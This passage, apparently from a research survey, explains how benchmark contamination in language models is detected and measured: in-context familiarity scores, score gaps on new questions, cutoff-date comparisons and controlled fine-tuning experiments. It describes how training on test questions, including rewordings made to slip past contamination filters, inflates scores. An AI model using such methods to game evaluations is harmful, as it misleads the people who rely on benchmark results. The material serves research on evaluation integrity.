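A different approach is to compare the model with itself. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, published a method called CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. The tester obtains the log-probability of each item twice, once by itself and once with another item from the same benchmark in front of it. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item usually raises the model's confidence, because it provides an example of the format and style. If the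 model has trained on the benchmark, the extra item adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorized. For each item, the tester calculates:

**Δ = average log-probability with the extra item − average log-probability without it**

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. If the extra item lowers the model's confidence on 850 of 1,000 questions, the score is 85%.

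Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning. Most datasets that a model had not seen scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, for example because their items were so varied that the extra item did not help the model. They therefore suggest comparing several models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers. On open models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999.

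A high CoDeC score does not prove that the test questions were in the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on MMLU questions, its CoDeC score also became high on MMLU questions outside the training set. Training on altered versions of the questions had a similar effect. CoDeC can therefore detect reworded material that a text search would miss, but it cannot reliably distinguish a leaked test from many very similar practice questions.

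CoDeC normally needs log-probabilities too. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) instead checked whether the next token the model writes matches the real text. The tester does this at selected points in a document, with and without related documents in front, and counts the points where the added context changed the result. In one example from a small open model, the context made 11 correct tokens wrong and corrected 2 in a patent text from the training data. In a newer patent text, it made 1 correct token wrong and corrected 10.

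Only about 10% of positions change, so checking every token would waste a lot of money. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document, favoring words that also appear in the added context. With 100 documents and two queries per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models, this method nearly matched CoDeC (an AUC of 0.95 against 0.96), while Min-K% scored 0.60. It did not work reliably on Claude Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. Lau and colleagues also note that if a model already predicts nearly every token of a benchmark correctly, the added context has few mistakes to correct, and the score depends on only a few positions. This problem will grow as models improve.

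As with other tests for traces, a familiarity score that shows no contamination may only mean that the test was too weak. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination audits reached the right conclusion. In their own experiments, exact copies of test items left a stronger signal than paraphrases, so these methods are probably weakest on paraphrases, which developers' filters are also most likely to miss. Later training can also weaken the traces these tests look for.

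### Does the score fall on new questions?

Another approach is to test the model on questions it cannot have seen and check whether its score falls. This works on any closed model because it only requires grading the answers. For example, GSM1k is a set of new arithmetic problems written to match the style and difficulty of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others scored about the same on both.

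A lower score on new questions may simply mean that they are harder. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, deal with this by comparing the suspect model with a group of other models. Their method has four steps:

1. Test about 20 reference models on both the original benchmark and a comparison benchmark.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the comparison.
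3. Test the suspect model on both, and subtract its predicted score on the original from its actual score.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the reference models and questions, to find out how easily chance could produce such a gap.

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark. From that score, the curve predicts 37% on the original benchmark, but the model gets 72%, a gap of 35 points with a p-value of 0.01%.

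The meaning of a gap depends on the comparison benchmark. If that benchmark rewords the original questions, a gap suggests that the model depends on the exact wording. If it has new questions of the same kind, a gap suggests that the model has an advantage on the specific questions in the original. A different benchmark for the same skill is the loosest comparison, because the two tests may differ in other ways. For example, Microsoft's Phi-2 scored about 36 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its score on MathQA, another mathematics test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format was responsible, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while in their setup MathQA required an immediate choice between options.

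When the comparison used new questions of the same kind, ConStat detected 98% of the models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated. Its estimates of the gap also closely followed the difference between scores on the contaminated half of each benchmark and scores on the other half. For other models, its accuracy depends on the reference models. If they have seen the benchmark too, the curve already includes some inflation, and ConStat will underestimate how much the tested model's score is inflated.

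The source of the comparison questions can also affect scores. Dekoninck and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write theirs, and warn that questions written by a model are probably easier for that model. A small experiment in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* may show this effect. GPT-4o reworded 100 MMLU questions, and the average score of six models fell by 5 points on the new versions. GPT-4o's score rose by 9 points, but with so few questions the rise could be due to chance.

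Rewording has a more serious weakness, because a model that has learned the answer to a question may recognize the question in other words. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four open models on the original wording of 100 benchmark questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, relative to questions that had not leaked. Comparing the two versions would have shown a gap of only 6 points and missed about 76% of the gain. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 50% to 113%), but even at its lower end, the comparison would miss half of the gain.

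Rewording can also produce a score gap where there was no leak. Opoku and Banahene note that, in the data Xiao and Cheng analyzed, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. They propose correcting for this with control questions that have never been public. The tester rewords these in the same way, measures the gap that rewording alone produces, and allows for some difference between the controls and the real benchmark. This caution makes the test less sensitive. In simulations, their rule for declaring contamination detected a real 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

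### What a training cutoff can and cannot show

A tester can also sort existing questions by date instead of writing new ones. If a model does better on questions published before its training cutoff than on later ones, the earlier questions may have been in its training data. The CodeForces check on GPT-4 described earlier worked this way.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues found that comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff can give different results depending on how the questions are written. They used a language model, o4-mini, to turn theorems from 26 months of mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 multi-step reasoning problems. They then tested eight models from four developers, with cutoff dates between October 2023 and January 2025. Scores did not drop after the cutoff. They averaged 2.2 points higher on problems from later papers, possibly because those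 problems were easier.

They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers, and the drop appeared. A model graded the answers, and the drop was small, between 0.7 and 2.3 points for the three models tested. On abstracts from an earlier dataset of mathematics papers, three other models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points.

The same thing happened with programming. LiveCodeBench is a collection of dated contest problems, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop in performance on problems published after their cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems so that the original solutions still worked, and the clear drop disappeared.

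An experiment with Olmo 2, a model with open training data, helps explain why. The researchers chose 40 papers that they knew were in the training data and wrote both kinds of question about each. They then ranked 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate which training documents contributed most to an output. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. The model had trained on all 40 papers, so a steady score across the cutoff date does not show that the source material was absent from training.

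A drop in score on later questions does not prove contamination either. Those questions may be harder, or they may depend on facts that emerged after the training data ended. In another part of the study, GPT-4o mini did 7.6 points worse on questions about news events from after its cutoff. We would expect a model to know less about recent news even if no test questions had leaked. Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is more informative for mathematics or programming problems, which a model can solve without recent knowledge, but only if the difficulty stays constant and the cutoff date applies to all of the training.

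### Why these tests do not give the exposure effect

If all of these tests came back positive for a closed model, an outsider could reasonably conclude that the model had trained on the benchmark, but would still not know how many points to subtract from its score.

Recall probes, ordering tests and familiarity scores provide evidence that a model has seen the test material. At best, they help estimate r, the share of items the model has seen, but knowing r alone is of little help in estimating score inflation.

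Score gaps are measured in percentage points, which makes them look more like an exposure effect, but they can also reflect differences in difficulty or format, or extra practice on similar problems. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this, since they define contamination as a high score that does not carry over to comparable tests, whatever the cause. If a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score, that model could fail their test even if no questions leaked. This definition is useful to someone choosing a model, who mainly wants to know whether the score can be trusted, but less useful for finding out what effect leaked questions had.

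The gap can also understate the effect of exposure, as in the CleanScore experiment, where most of the gain carried over to the reworded questions. An outsider therefore cannot treat the gap as an upper or lower limit on that effect.

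## How does a contamination experiment on an open-weight model work?

Outsiders cannot train a closed-weight model with and without test material to measure the effect of exposure, so they deliberately contaminate an open-weight model instead.

### The procedure, step by step

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a thorough version of this experiment with 250 murder mysteries from MuSR. Each one is a long story with two suspects, and the model has to work out who the murderer is. The procedure has six steps:

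1. Choose a model. They used the base versions (pretrained but not yet post-trained) of Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.
2. Split the benchmark into seen and unseen items, here 125 mysteries each.
3. Build two training sets of equal size. The clean set had 10,000 ordinary post-training examples. The contaminated set was the same, except that semantic duplicates of the seen mysteries, four for each, took the place of 500 examples.
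4. Train one copy of the model on each set, with the same settings. Both copies went through their set ten times.
5. Test both copies on the original wording of the seen and unseen items, and on a control benchmark. The control here was TrueDetective, another collection of detective puzzles.
6. Subtract the clean copy's scores from the contaminated copy's scores.

They also trained a third copy on a set with exact duplicates, to compare the two kinds of leak.

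Replacing examples keeps the training sets the same size. If the researchers had added the duplicates instead, the contaminated copy would also have had 5% more training, and some of its advantage might have come from that.

The contaminated set had four duplicates of each seen mystery in 10,000 examples, which matches the researchers' estimate of how common semantic duplicates of any one MBPP task are in Olmo 3's data. But all 125 seen mysteries leaked at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the set. Over ten passes, the model also saw a version of each seen mystery 40 times.

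The quality of the worked solutions in the training data also affects the score. In a related experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model write out the reasoning for each mystery before they trained Olmo 3 on it. After training on exact duplicates, Olmo 3 reached 87.1% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. A model can therefore learn more from a leaked question when the reasoning that comes with it is better, so a fair clean set should contain other problems with solutions of similar quality.

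### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated copy and starting model, on seen items | Differences in difficulty between questions | Gains from any additional training |
| Contaminated and clean copies, on seen items | Gains from ordinary additional training | Whether the model learned these items or this type of question |
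| Contaminated and clean copies, on unseen items | Recall of individual answers, if the score still rises | Whether the gain extends beyond this benchmark |
| Contaminated and clean copies, on a control benchmark | A broad improvement in ability, if the score stays flat | Whether the control could have registered an improvement |

The results for Qwen3 show why the clean copy is necessary. The model got 55.4% of the seen mysteries right before the experiment and 73.6% after training on semantic duplicates, a rise of 18.2 points. But the clean copy also improved, to 60.4%, so the exposure effect was 13.2 points. The other 5 points came from training on ordinary examples.

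The clean copy can also get worse during training. Olmo 3's clean copy scored 57.4% on the unseen mysteries after five passes through the training set and 51.0% after ten. Part of the final gap between the two Olmo 3 copies comes from this decline, so it helps to report scores at several points during training.

Comparing a single copy's scores on the seen and unseen halves is less reliable. Before training, Qwen3 already scored 4.2 points higher on the half it would later see than on the other half. With only 125 questions in each half, random splits will often produce differences of this size. Comparing the two copies on the same questions avoids this problem.

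The control benchmark has to be one on which the model could plausibly improve. TrueDetective was a poor choice because, in the related experiment, Olmo 3 scored about 28% on it before training, while random guessing would give about 24%. If a test is far too hard for a model, the model's score may stay flat even if its reasoning has improved a little. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

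The experiment must also rule out the possibility that any material on a similar subject would have helped. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts that a similarity search had ranked closest to the benchmark, and the MuSR score barely changed.

Some studies omit the clean copy. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, contaminated ten models to test whether rewriting a benchmark protects it from leaks. In their "mild" recipe, they mixed the test questions with 20,000 general instruction-following examples and trained each model on the mixture once. In the "intensive" recipe, they trained each model on the test questions alone, three times. They compared the contaminated models with the original ones, not with copies trained only on the 20,000 general examples. Some of the changes they measured under the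 mild recipe may therefore come from the general examples rather than the test questions.

Their checks on the contamination are worth copying, though. They confirmed that accuracy usually rose, and that the models still correctly answered more than 90% of the questions they had originally got right. They also measured how well each model predicted unrelated text, to make sure the training had not damaged it. Without such checks, a small exposure effect could mean the training had failed.

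### How LoRA differs from full training

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory when there are billions of them. Many experiments instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters called an adapter. Where the original model uses a matrix of weights W, the adapted model uses:

**W + (a / r) × B × A**

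Training changes only B and A, which are two narrow matrices. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and the number a controls the adapter's strength. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers to train, or 0.8% as many.

A LoRA adapter adds few parameters to a model, so it may be too small to memorize a benchmark. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the capacity of adapters by training them on random sequences of tokens, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorizing them. On a very small model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At about the same size, adapters on the model's MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately,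 stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while those on its attention layers, which combine information from different positions, stored 2.03.

An adapter is unlikely to lack the capacity to memorize which options are correct on a multiple-choice benchmark. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5 0.5B, with 550,000 parameters, stored about 1.2 million bits, while the answers to 1,000 four-option questions take only 2,000 bits. Memorizing long worked solutions would take much more capacity.

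An adapter that can memorize its training data may not do so in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, repeating each paper up to 20 times, then ran plagiarism-detection software on text the models generated. With full fine-tuning and 20 copies, the software flagged more than half of the smallest model's texts as paraphrases of the training data. With LoRA adapters, the rate stayed close to zero regardless of the number of copies or the model's size.

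LoRA experiments may still find an exposure effect. Wang and Li looked at what a model writes with no prompt, which is a much harder test of memory than asking it a question it has seen. They also used the same learning rate for every method, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA is particularly sensitive to the learning rate. LoRA might have memorized more with a better-suited one.

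There is still good reason to expect some difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In experiments described in the same survey, models trained with LoRA stayed closer to what they had learned in pretraining but fitted the new examples less closely than fully fine-tuned models did. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods also change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways.

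Spiesberger and colleagues, who used rank-16 adapters for their experiments on halves of benchmarks, reply that any limits of LoRA apply equally to all the conditions they compared. The adapter's small size alone therefore cannot favor one training set, but LoRA could still change the measured size of the effect. If LoRA is worse at memorizing particular items than at learning a general type of question, the gains on seen and unseen items will look more alike than they would after full fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that the absolute effects may differ.

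### Open weights do not guarantee a clean start

The procedure assumes that the model has not already been trained on the benchmark. A researcher cannot confirm this just by downloading the weights, and the assumption is clearly false in some cases for one popular family of substitute models.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginnings of problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark, and had them continue the text. One prompt was only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The full problem is to count the values of n for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5 7B completed it word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different problem, about divisors.

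This table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly:

| Model | MATH-500, first 60% given | MATH-500, first 40% given | LiveMathBench, first 60% given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 54.6% | 39.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 8.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0% |

The version of LiveMathBench in the experiment came out in May 2025, after the models. The Qwen models completed none of its 100 problems, which suggests that they were not simply good at guessing how mathematics problems end. Llama's low completion rates suggest that the MATH-500 problems were not especially predictable either. Qwen2.5-Math also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when it had only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. These results are hard to explain without contamination.

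Contamination varied greatly between benchmarks. Given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition, 0.4% of those from MinervaMath (another mathematics test), and none from the 2025 AIME. A model may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a closed model when studying one benchmark but useless for another.

Qwen2.5's exposure to MATH-500 had already confounded research on reinforcement learning. Earlier studies had found that training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5's scores but helped Llama little or not at all. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards reliably improved scores but random rewards did not. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen2.5 retrieve answers it had memorized. However, the arithmetic problems are quite different from MATH-500, and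 training on them required partial credit, so the experiments differed in more than contamination.

Researchers have a better chance of checking for contamination when a model's training data is open. Sabharwal, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) list the datasets for each stage of Olmo 3's training in their report on the model. This allowed Spiesberger and colleagues to search the data, where they found the leaked ZebraLogic puzzles described earlier. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles that ask the solver to fill in a grid using clues. The reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of them, including at least 70% of those with a grid of four by four or larger.

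Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement learning stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leaked puzzles probably caused this rise. They may be right, but the stage included about 169,000 prompts, and the score had already risen 10.4 points in the previous stage, where they found no ZebraLogic duplicates. Only a second run without the leaked puzzles could show how much of the 4.5-point rise those puzzles caused.

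The researchers acknowledge that the leak also affected their own experiment. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of ZebraLogic and treated the other half as unseen, but many of those puzzles were already in the reinforcement learning data.

Even a search of published data can miss an earlier leak. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the post-training datasets for the version of Olmo 3 they studied, but only 1% of the pretraining data, because the full set was too large for their budget. If a single web page with a test question was in the pretraining data, a random 1% sample would miss it 99% of the time. Even if there were 100 such pages, the sample would have a 37% chance of missing them all. Spiesberger and colleagues found no MuSR problems, which makes MuSR a good choice for Olmo 3, though the rest of the pretraining data could still contain some.

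Researchers who lack the training data can screen models for contamination with the detection methods described earlier. Sun and colleagues applied three tests to 14 models: Min-K%, the ordering test and a test that hides one of the wrong options. They kept only the ten that passed every test on all five benchmarks, and they criticize earlier studies for skipping this step. Screening is better than assuming a model is clean, but a model that passes may still have seen the benchmark.

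### Does earlier exposure cancel out?

Spiesberger and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the two Qwen models they used. They argue that any earlier exposure affects the clean and contaminated copies alike. Both copies start from the same weights, so subtracting one score from the other should remove the effect of that exposure.

This works if earlier exposure adds the same number of points to both scores. It fails if the model had already learned some of the answers, because the new exposure cannot teach them again. Suppose a model would get 50% of the seen items right without any exposure and 90% after training on them:

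| Earlier exposure | Clean copy | Contaminated copy | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Adds 5 points to both copies | 55% | 95% | 40 points |
| Has already taught the model 40% of the items | 66% | 90% | 24 points |

In the last row, the clean copy gets 90% right on the items it learned earlier and 50% on the others, so its score is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66%. The new training can help only with the remaining 60% of the items. If s is the share of items that the model had already learned, then:

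**measured effect = (1 − s) × full effect**

The 24 points are a correct estimate of the effect of the additional exposure. But someone who wants to know how much a leak raised a commercial model's score needs the 40-point figure, because that question requires a comparison with a model that never saw the test.

Earlier exposure to the mysteries can make the measured effect of contamination too small, which is easiest to see when the contaminated copy gets everything right. After ten passes through a training set with exact duplicates, Qwen3.5 answered 100% of the seen mysteries correctly, while its clean copy got 62.3%, a measured effect of 37.7 points. The contaminated copy could not have scored any higher, so any points that earlier exposure added to the clean copy's score would have reduced the measured effect by the same amount. If it added 10 points, for example, the full effect would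 have been 47.7 points.

For the Qwen models and MuSR, the loss is probably small. A model that guesses between two suspects will be right about half the time, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 scored between 51% and 56% before the experiment, so they can hardly have been using many memorized answers. They may still have had some knowledge they could not yet use, since base models often have trouble with the format of a test.

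Such hidden knowledge could even make the measured effect too large. If a model has half-learned an answer, a few more examples may bring it out, while a model that had never seen the question would need many more. Wu and colleagues explain the random-reward results in a similar way, arguing that the training made memorized answers easier to retrieve without teaching any new ones. So whether the measured effect is too large or too small depends on how well the model had learned the items before the experiment.

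If Olmo 3 had learned every leaked ZebraLogic puzzle perfectly, it would have scored at least 49.5%. It scored about 37% before the researchers fine-tuned it, so even if all its correct answers were to leaked puzzles, it got at least a quarter of the leaked puzzles wrong.

Reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to make a model memorize answers, because it can reinforce only answers that the model produces itself. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in their training data and compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the secrets, and GRPO stored none.

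Researchers can reduce the problem by using test material that is newer than the model. Wang and Li chose papers from 2023 for GPT-2, which had finished training years earlier. Another option is fictional material. Sun and colleagues' benchmarks included RepliQA, which asks questions about documents describing fictional people and places. It was released in December 2024, after the models in their study. But RepliQA is now public too, so newer models may have been trained on it.

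### LeakScale: invented facts and two adapters

*LeakScale*, by Singh, avoids earlier exposure by generating new facts for the experiment. One of its tasks involves a Python function that selects records whose value is above a threshold. The prompt gives four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9) and an arbitrary key. A private registry lists the correct threshold for that key. The prompt contains no clue to the answer, so a model that has not seen the registry can only guess.

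The model chooses one of the four values, and a program looks up the finished code for that choice. Singh had already run all four versions on hidden test data. He kept a task only if one version passed every check and each of the others failed at least a quarter of them. This makes the grading exact, but it also means the models never write any code.

Half of the 2,048 task families are in Python and half are in the database language SQL. Each family has three versions that share a key and a correct value: the original, a paraphrase, and a restructured version with new names for the data fields or tables.

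For each model and language, Singh divided the 1,024 families into two equal groups, then trained LoRA adapter A on the first group's registry entries and adapter B on the second group's. Each entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats, which gives 512 × 2 × 32 = 32,768 examples per adapter, between 8% and 19% of the training examples. The rest was background material that both adapters shared.

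Every family is therefore exposed for one adapter and new to the other. The quantity to be estimated, or estimand, is the average difference between the two:

**τ = (1 / N) × Σ (accuracy of the exposed adapter − accuracy of the unexposed adapter)**

The sum runs over all N families for one model and language, and each accuracy is an average over 16 answers. Suppose there are two families. Adapter A was trained on the first and answers it correctly 8 times out of 16, while adapter B is correct 4 times, a difference of 25 points. Adapter B was trained on the second and answers it correctly 5 times out of 16, while A is correct 4 times, a difference of 6.25 points. The average effect is about 15.6 points.

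This design controls for differences in difficulty, because each family is compared with itself. It also controls for one adapter being better overall. If A were 3 points more accurate on everything, the difference would be 3 points higher for families in the first group and 3 points lower for those in the second. The groups are the same size, so the error cancels.

The starting point is also easy to check. Before training, the models got between 24.6% and 25.0% of the original tasks right, which is what guessing among four options should give. A score of 60% on an ordinary benchmark would be harder to interpret, because it could come from any mixture of ability and earlier exposure.

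Singh tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, with the following results:

| Model and language | Temperature | Adapter strength | Effect, original | Effect, paraphrase | Effect, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 0.7 | 0.31 | 3.22 points | 3.21 points | 3.28 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 0.7 | 0.41 | 7.20 points | 7.50 points | 2.80 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 1.8 | 0.44 | 10.66 points | 10.31 points | 5.60 points |
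| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 0.7 | 0.28 | 4.26 points | 4.09 points | 4.51 points |

All twelve effects are positive, with 95% intervals that exclude zero, so training on the registry entries clearly raised the scores. The intervals cover only variation between task families, however. Singh trained each adapter once, so we do not know how much the results would change if he repeated the training.

The effect sizes are harder to interpret because temperature and adapter strength differed between combinations of model and language. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among possible answers. Adapter strength multiplies the adapter's changes to the model, so 0 gives the original model and 1 applies the adapter at full strength. Singh fixed both settings separately for each combination before seeing the main results.

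The table therefore doesn't show how contamination depends on model size. Gemma, the larger model, had the larger effect in SQL, but Mistral had the larger effect in Python. In both languages, the model with the stronger adapter had the larger effect. Adapter strength may not be the whole explanation, but the experiment cannot separate it from the differences between the models. All the adapters also ran at less than half strength, and the effects might have been much larger at full strength. The range from 3.22 to 10.66 points can't be used to estimate how many points a leak adds to a typical benchmark score.

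The paraphrase results are also less striking than they look, because the key stayed the same in every version and a model needs only the key to recall the correct value. The average effect was 6.3 points on both the original tasks and the paraphrases, and 4.1 points on the restructured versions. Questions in ordinary benchmarks have no such key, so a model has to recognize them from their content. The drop for two of the restructured sets is more interesting because it suggests that the adapters had partly tied the answer to the surrounding text.

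A model also cannot generalize from invented facts. The value for one key gives no clue to the value for another, so the adapters stayed at about 25% on families they had not trained on. Questions in a real benchmark resemble one another, and training on half of them can improve the score on the other half. LeakScale's subtraction would remove that shared gain. If two adapters each trained on a different half of MuSR, and both improved by about 20 points on both halves, as Olmo 3 did, the estimated effect would be close to zero.

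## How much do open models gain when fine-tuned on test questions?

Fine-tuning an open model on test questions can raise its score by anywhere from less than one point to more than 90. The gain depends on the model, the benchmark, how often the questions appear and what else is in the training data.

### Early experiments

In 2023, two groups tested how high a small model could score after training on the test itself. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, gave four open-weight models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters further training on increasingly revealing material. The largest of them, Llama 2 7B, had these scores on MMLU:

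| Further training | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| None | 43.0% |
| MMLU's official practice set, taken from other multiple-choice tests | 51.6% |
| Practice sets for all the benchmarks in the study | 52.2% |
| The same, with the exact prompts used for testing | 56.0% |
| The same, with the test questions as well | 96.3% |

Practice on other multiple-choice tests, without any MMLU test questions, had already added almost 9 points.

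After training on the test questions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model phi-1.5 beat LLaMA 65B, which had not had this training, on 10 of 16 benchmarks. Five of the other six required the model to write out its reasoning or its answer. Phi-1.5's score on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K fell from 28.5% to 22.8%, although the test set was in its training data.

The second group used only reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a stronger model rephrase each test item and retry whenever a standard filter detected the result. After training on these versions, Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on the programming test HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Training on MMLU questions and options translated into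 Chinese also raised Llama 2 13B's score on the English test, to 80.9%.

These experiments show how much a developer could gain by cheating, but they are a poor guide to the effect of an accidental leak. Yang and colleagues trained only on rephrased versions of the test, going through the MMLU set 16 times. They had no unseen items or clean copy for comparison.

### What was in Olmo 3's training data?

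Spiesberger and colleagues first looked at how much test material a real training set contains. They converted about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data and each benchmark item into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. For each problem in MBPP and CodeForces, they drew candidates from the most similar 0.1% of the training texts. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test problem, and a stronger Gemini model to check the positive answers.

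They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure is probably too low. When the researchers compared the first judge's verdicts with their own on 190 pairs, it had accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. A search that checked only the single most similar text would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

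Not all of these matches are clearly contamination, so the 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it seems. In 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP ones, the two problem statements were different but the same algorithm solved both. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. A programmer who knew the standard method for the second problem could adapt it to the first, and most people would call that learning to program. Other MBPP tasks, such as calculating the volume of a sphere, are so simple that a large collection of code is almost bound to contain them.

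Published filters miss nearly all of these duplicates, as described earlier. The table shows how much some of them removed:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: any shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: any shared sequence of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
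| All the methods they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The test may slightly understate how well these filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and probably removed some of the easier cases.

### Three benchmarks with different results

To test how such duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark, then tested it on the original wording of both halves. MuSR's creators generated each murder mystery from a tree of facts, so the researchers could write a new story from the same tree or change the clues about the innocent suspect. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues and replaced categories, such as colors with shapes. For MBPP, they used reworded tasks and alternative programs that passed the same checks.

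The table shows the change in points from Olmo 3's score before this training:

| Benchmark and starting score | Duplicates used | Seen items | Unseen items | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | Exact | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 (TrueDetective) |
| MuSR | New story, same facts | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Exact | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 (ARC-Challenge) |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
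| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased, shuffled and with new categories | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Exact | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 (HumanEval) |
| MBPP | Reworded tasks and new programs | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the model improved equally on both halves, so it cannot have relied on remembering who the murderer was. It may have learned how this kind of mystery works, or picked up better reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the worked solutions and scores 91.6% on MuSR, or both. This part of the study had no clean copy, so the 20-point gain could come from either.

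Fine-tuning on exact duplicates of MBPP items looked much more like memorization, since nearly all of the gain was on seen items. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised scores on both the seen and unseen halves, but each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7-point gain on unseen items could be chance.

Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates barely changed ZebraLogic scores, and the most heavily altered duplicates made the model worse. The researchers suspect that these puzzles and their accompanying reasoning were too different from the test. The ZebraLogic results are also the hardest to interpret because of the earlier leak into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

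Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that the gains extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that they don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. TrueDetective has the weakness described earlier, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so a model could get better at logic puzzles without improving on it. HumanEval is the only control that tests nearly the same skill as its benchmark and on which the model started well above chance. After Olmo 3 was trained on semantic duplicates of MBPP, its HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than its MBPP score did. The duplicates were varied, working programs written by a stronger model, so training on them may simply have made Olmo 3 better at programming.

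### What happens at a realistic dose?

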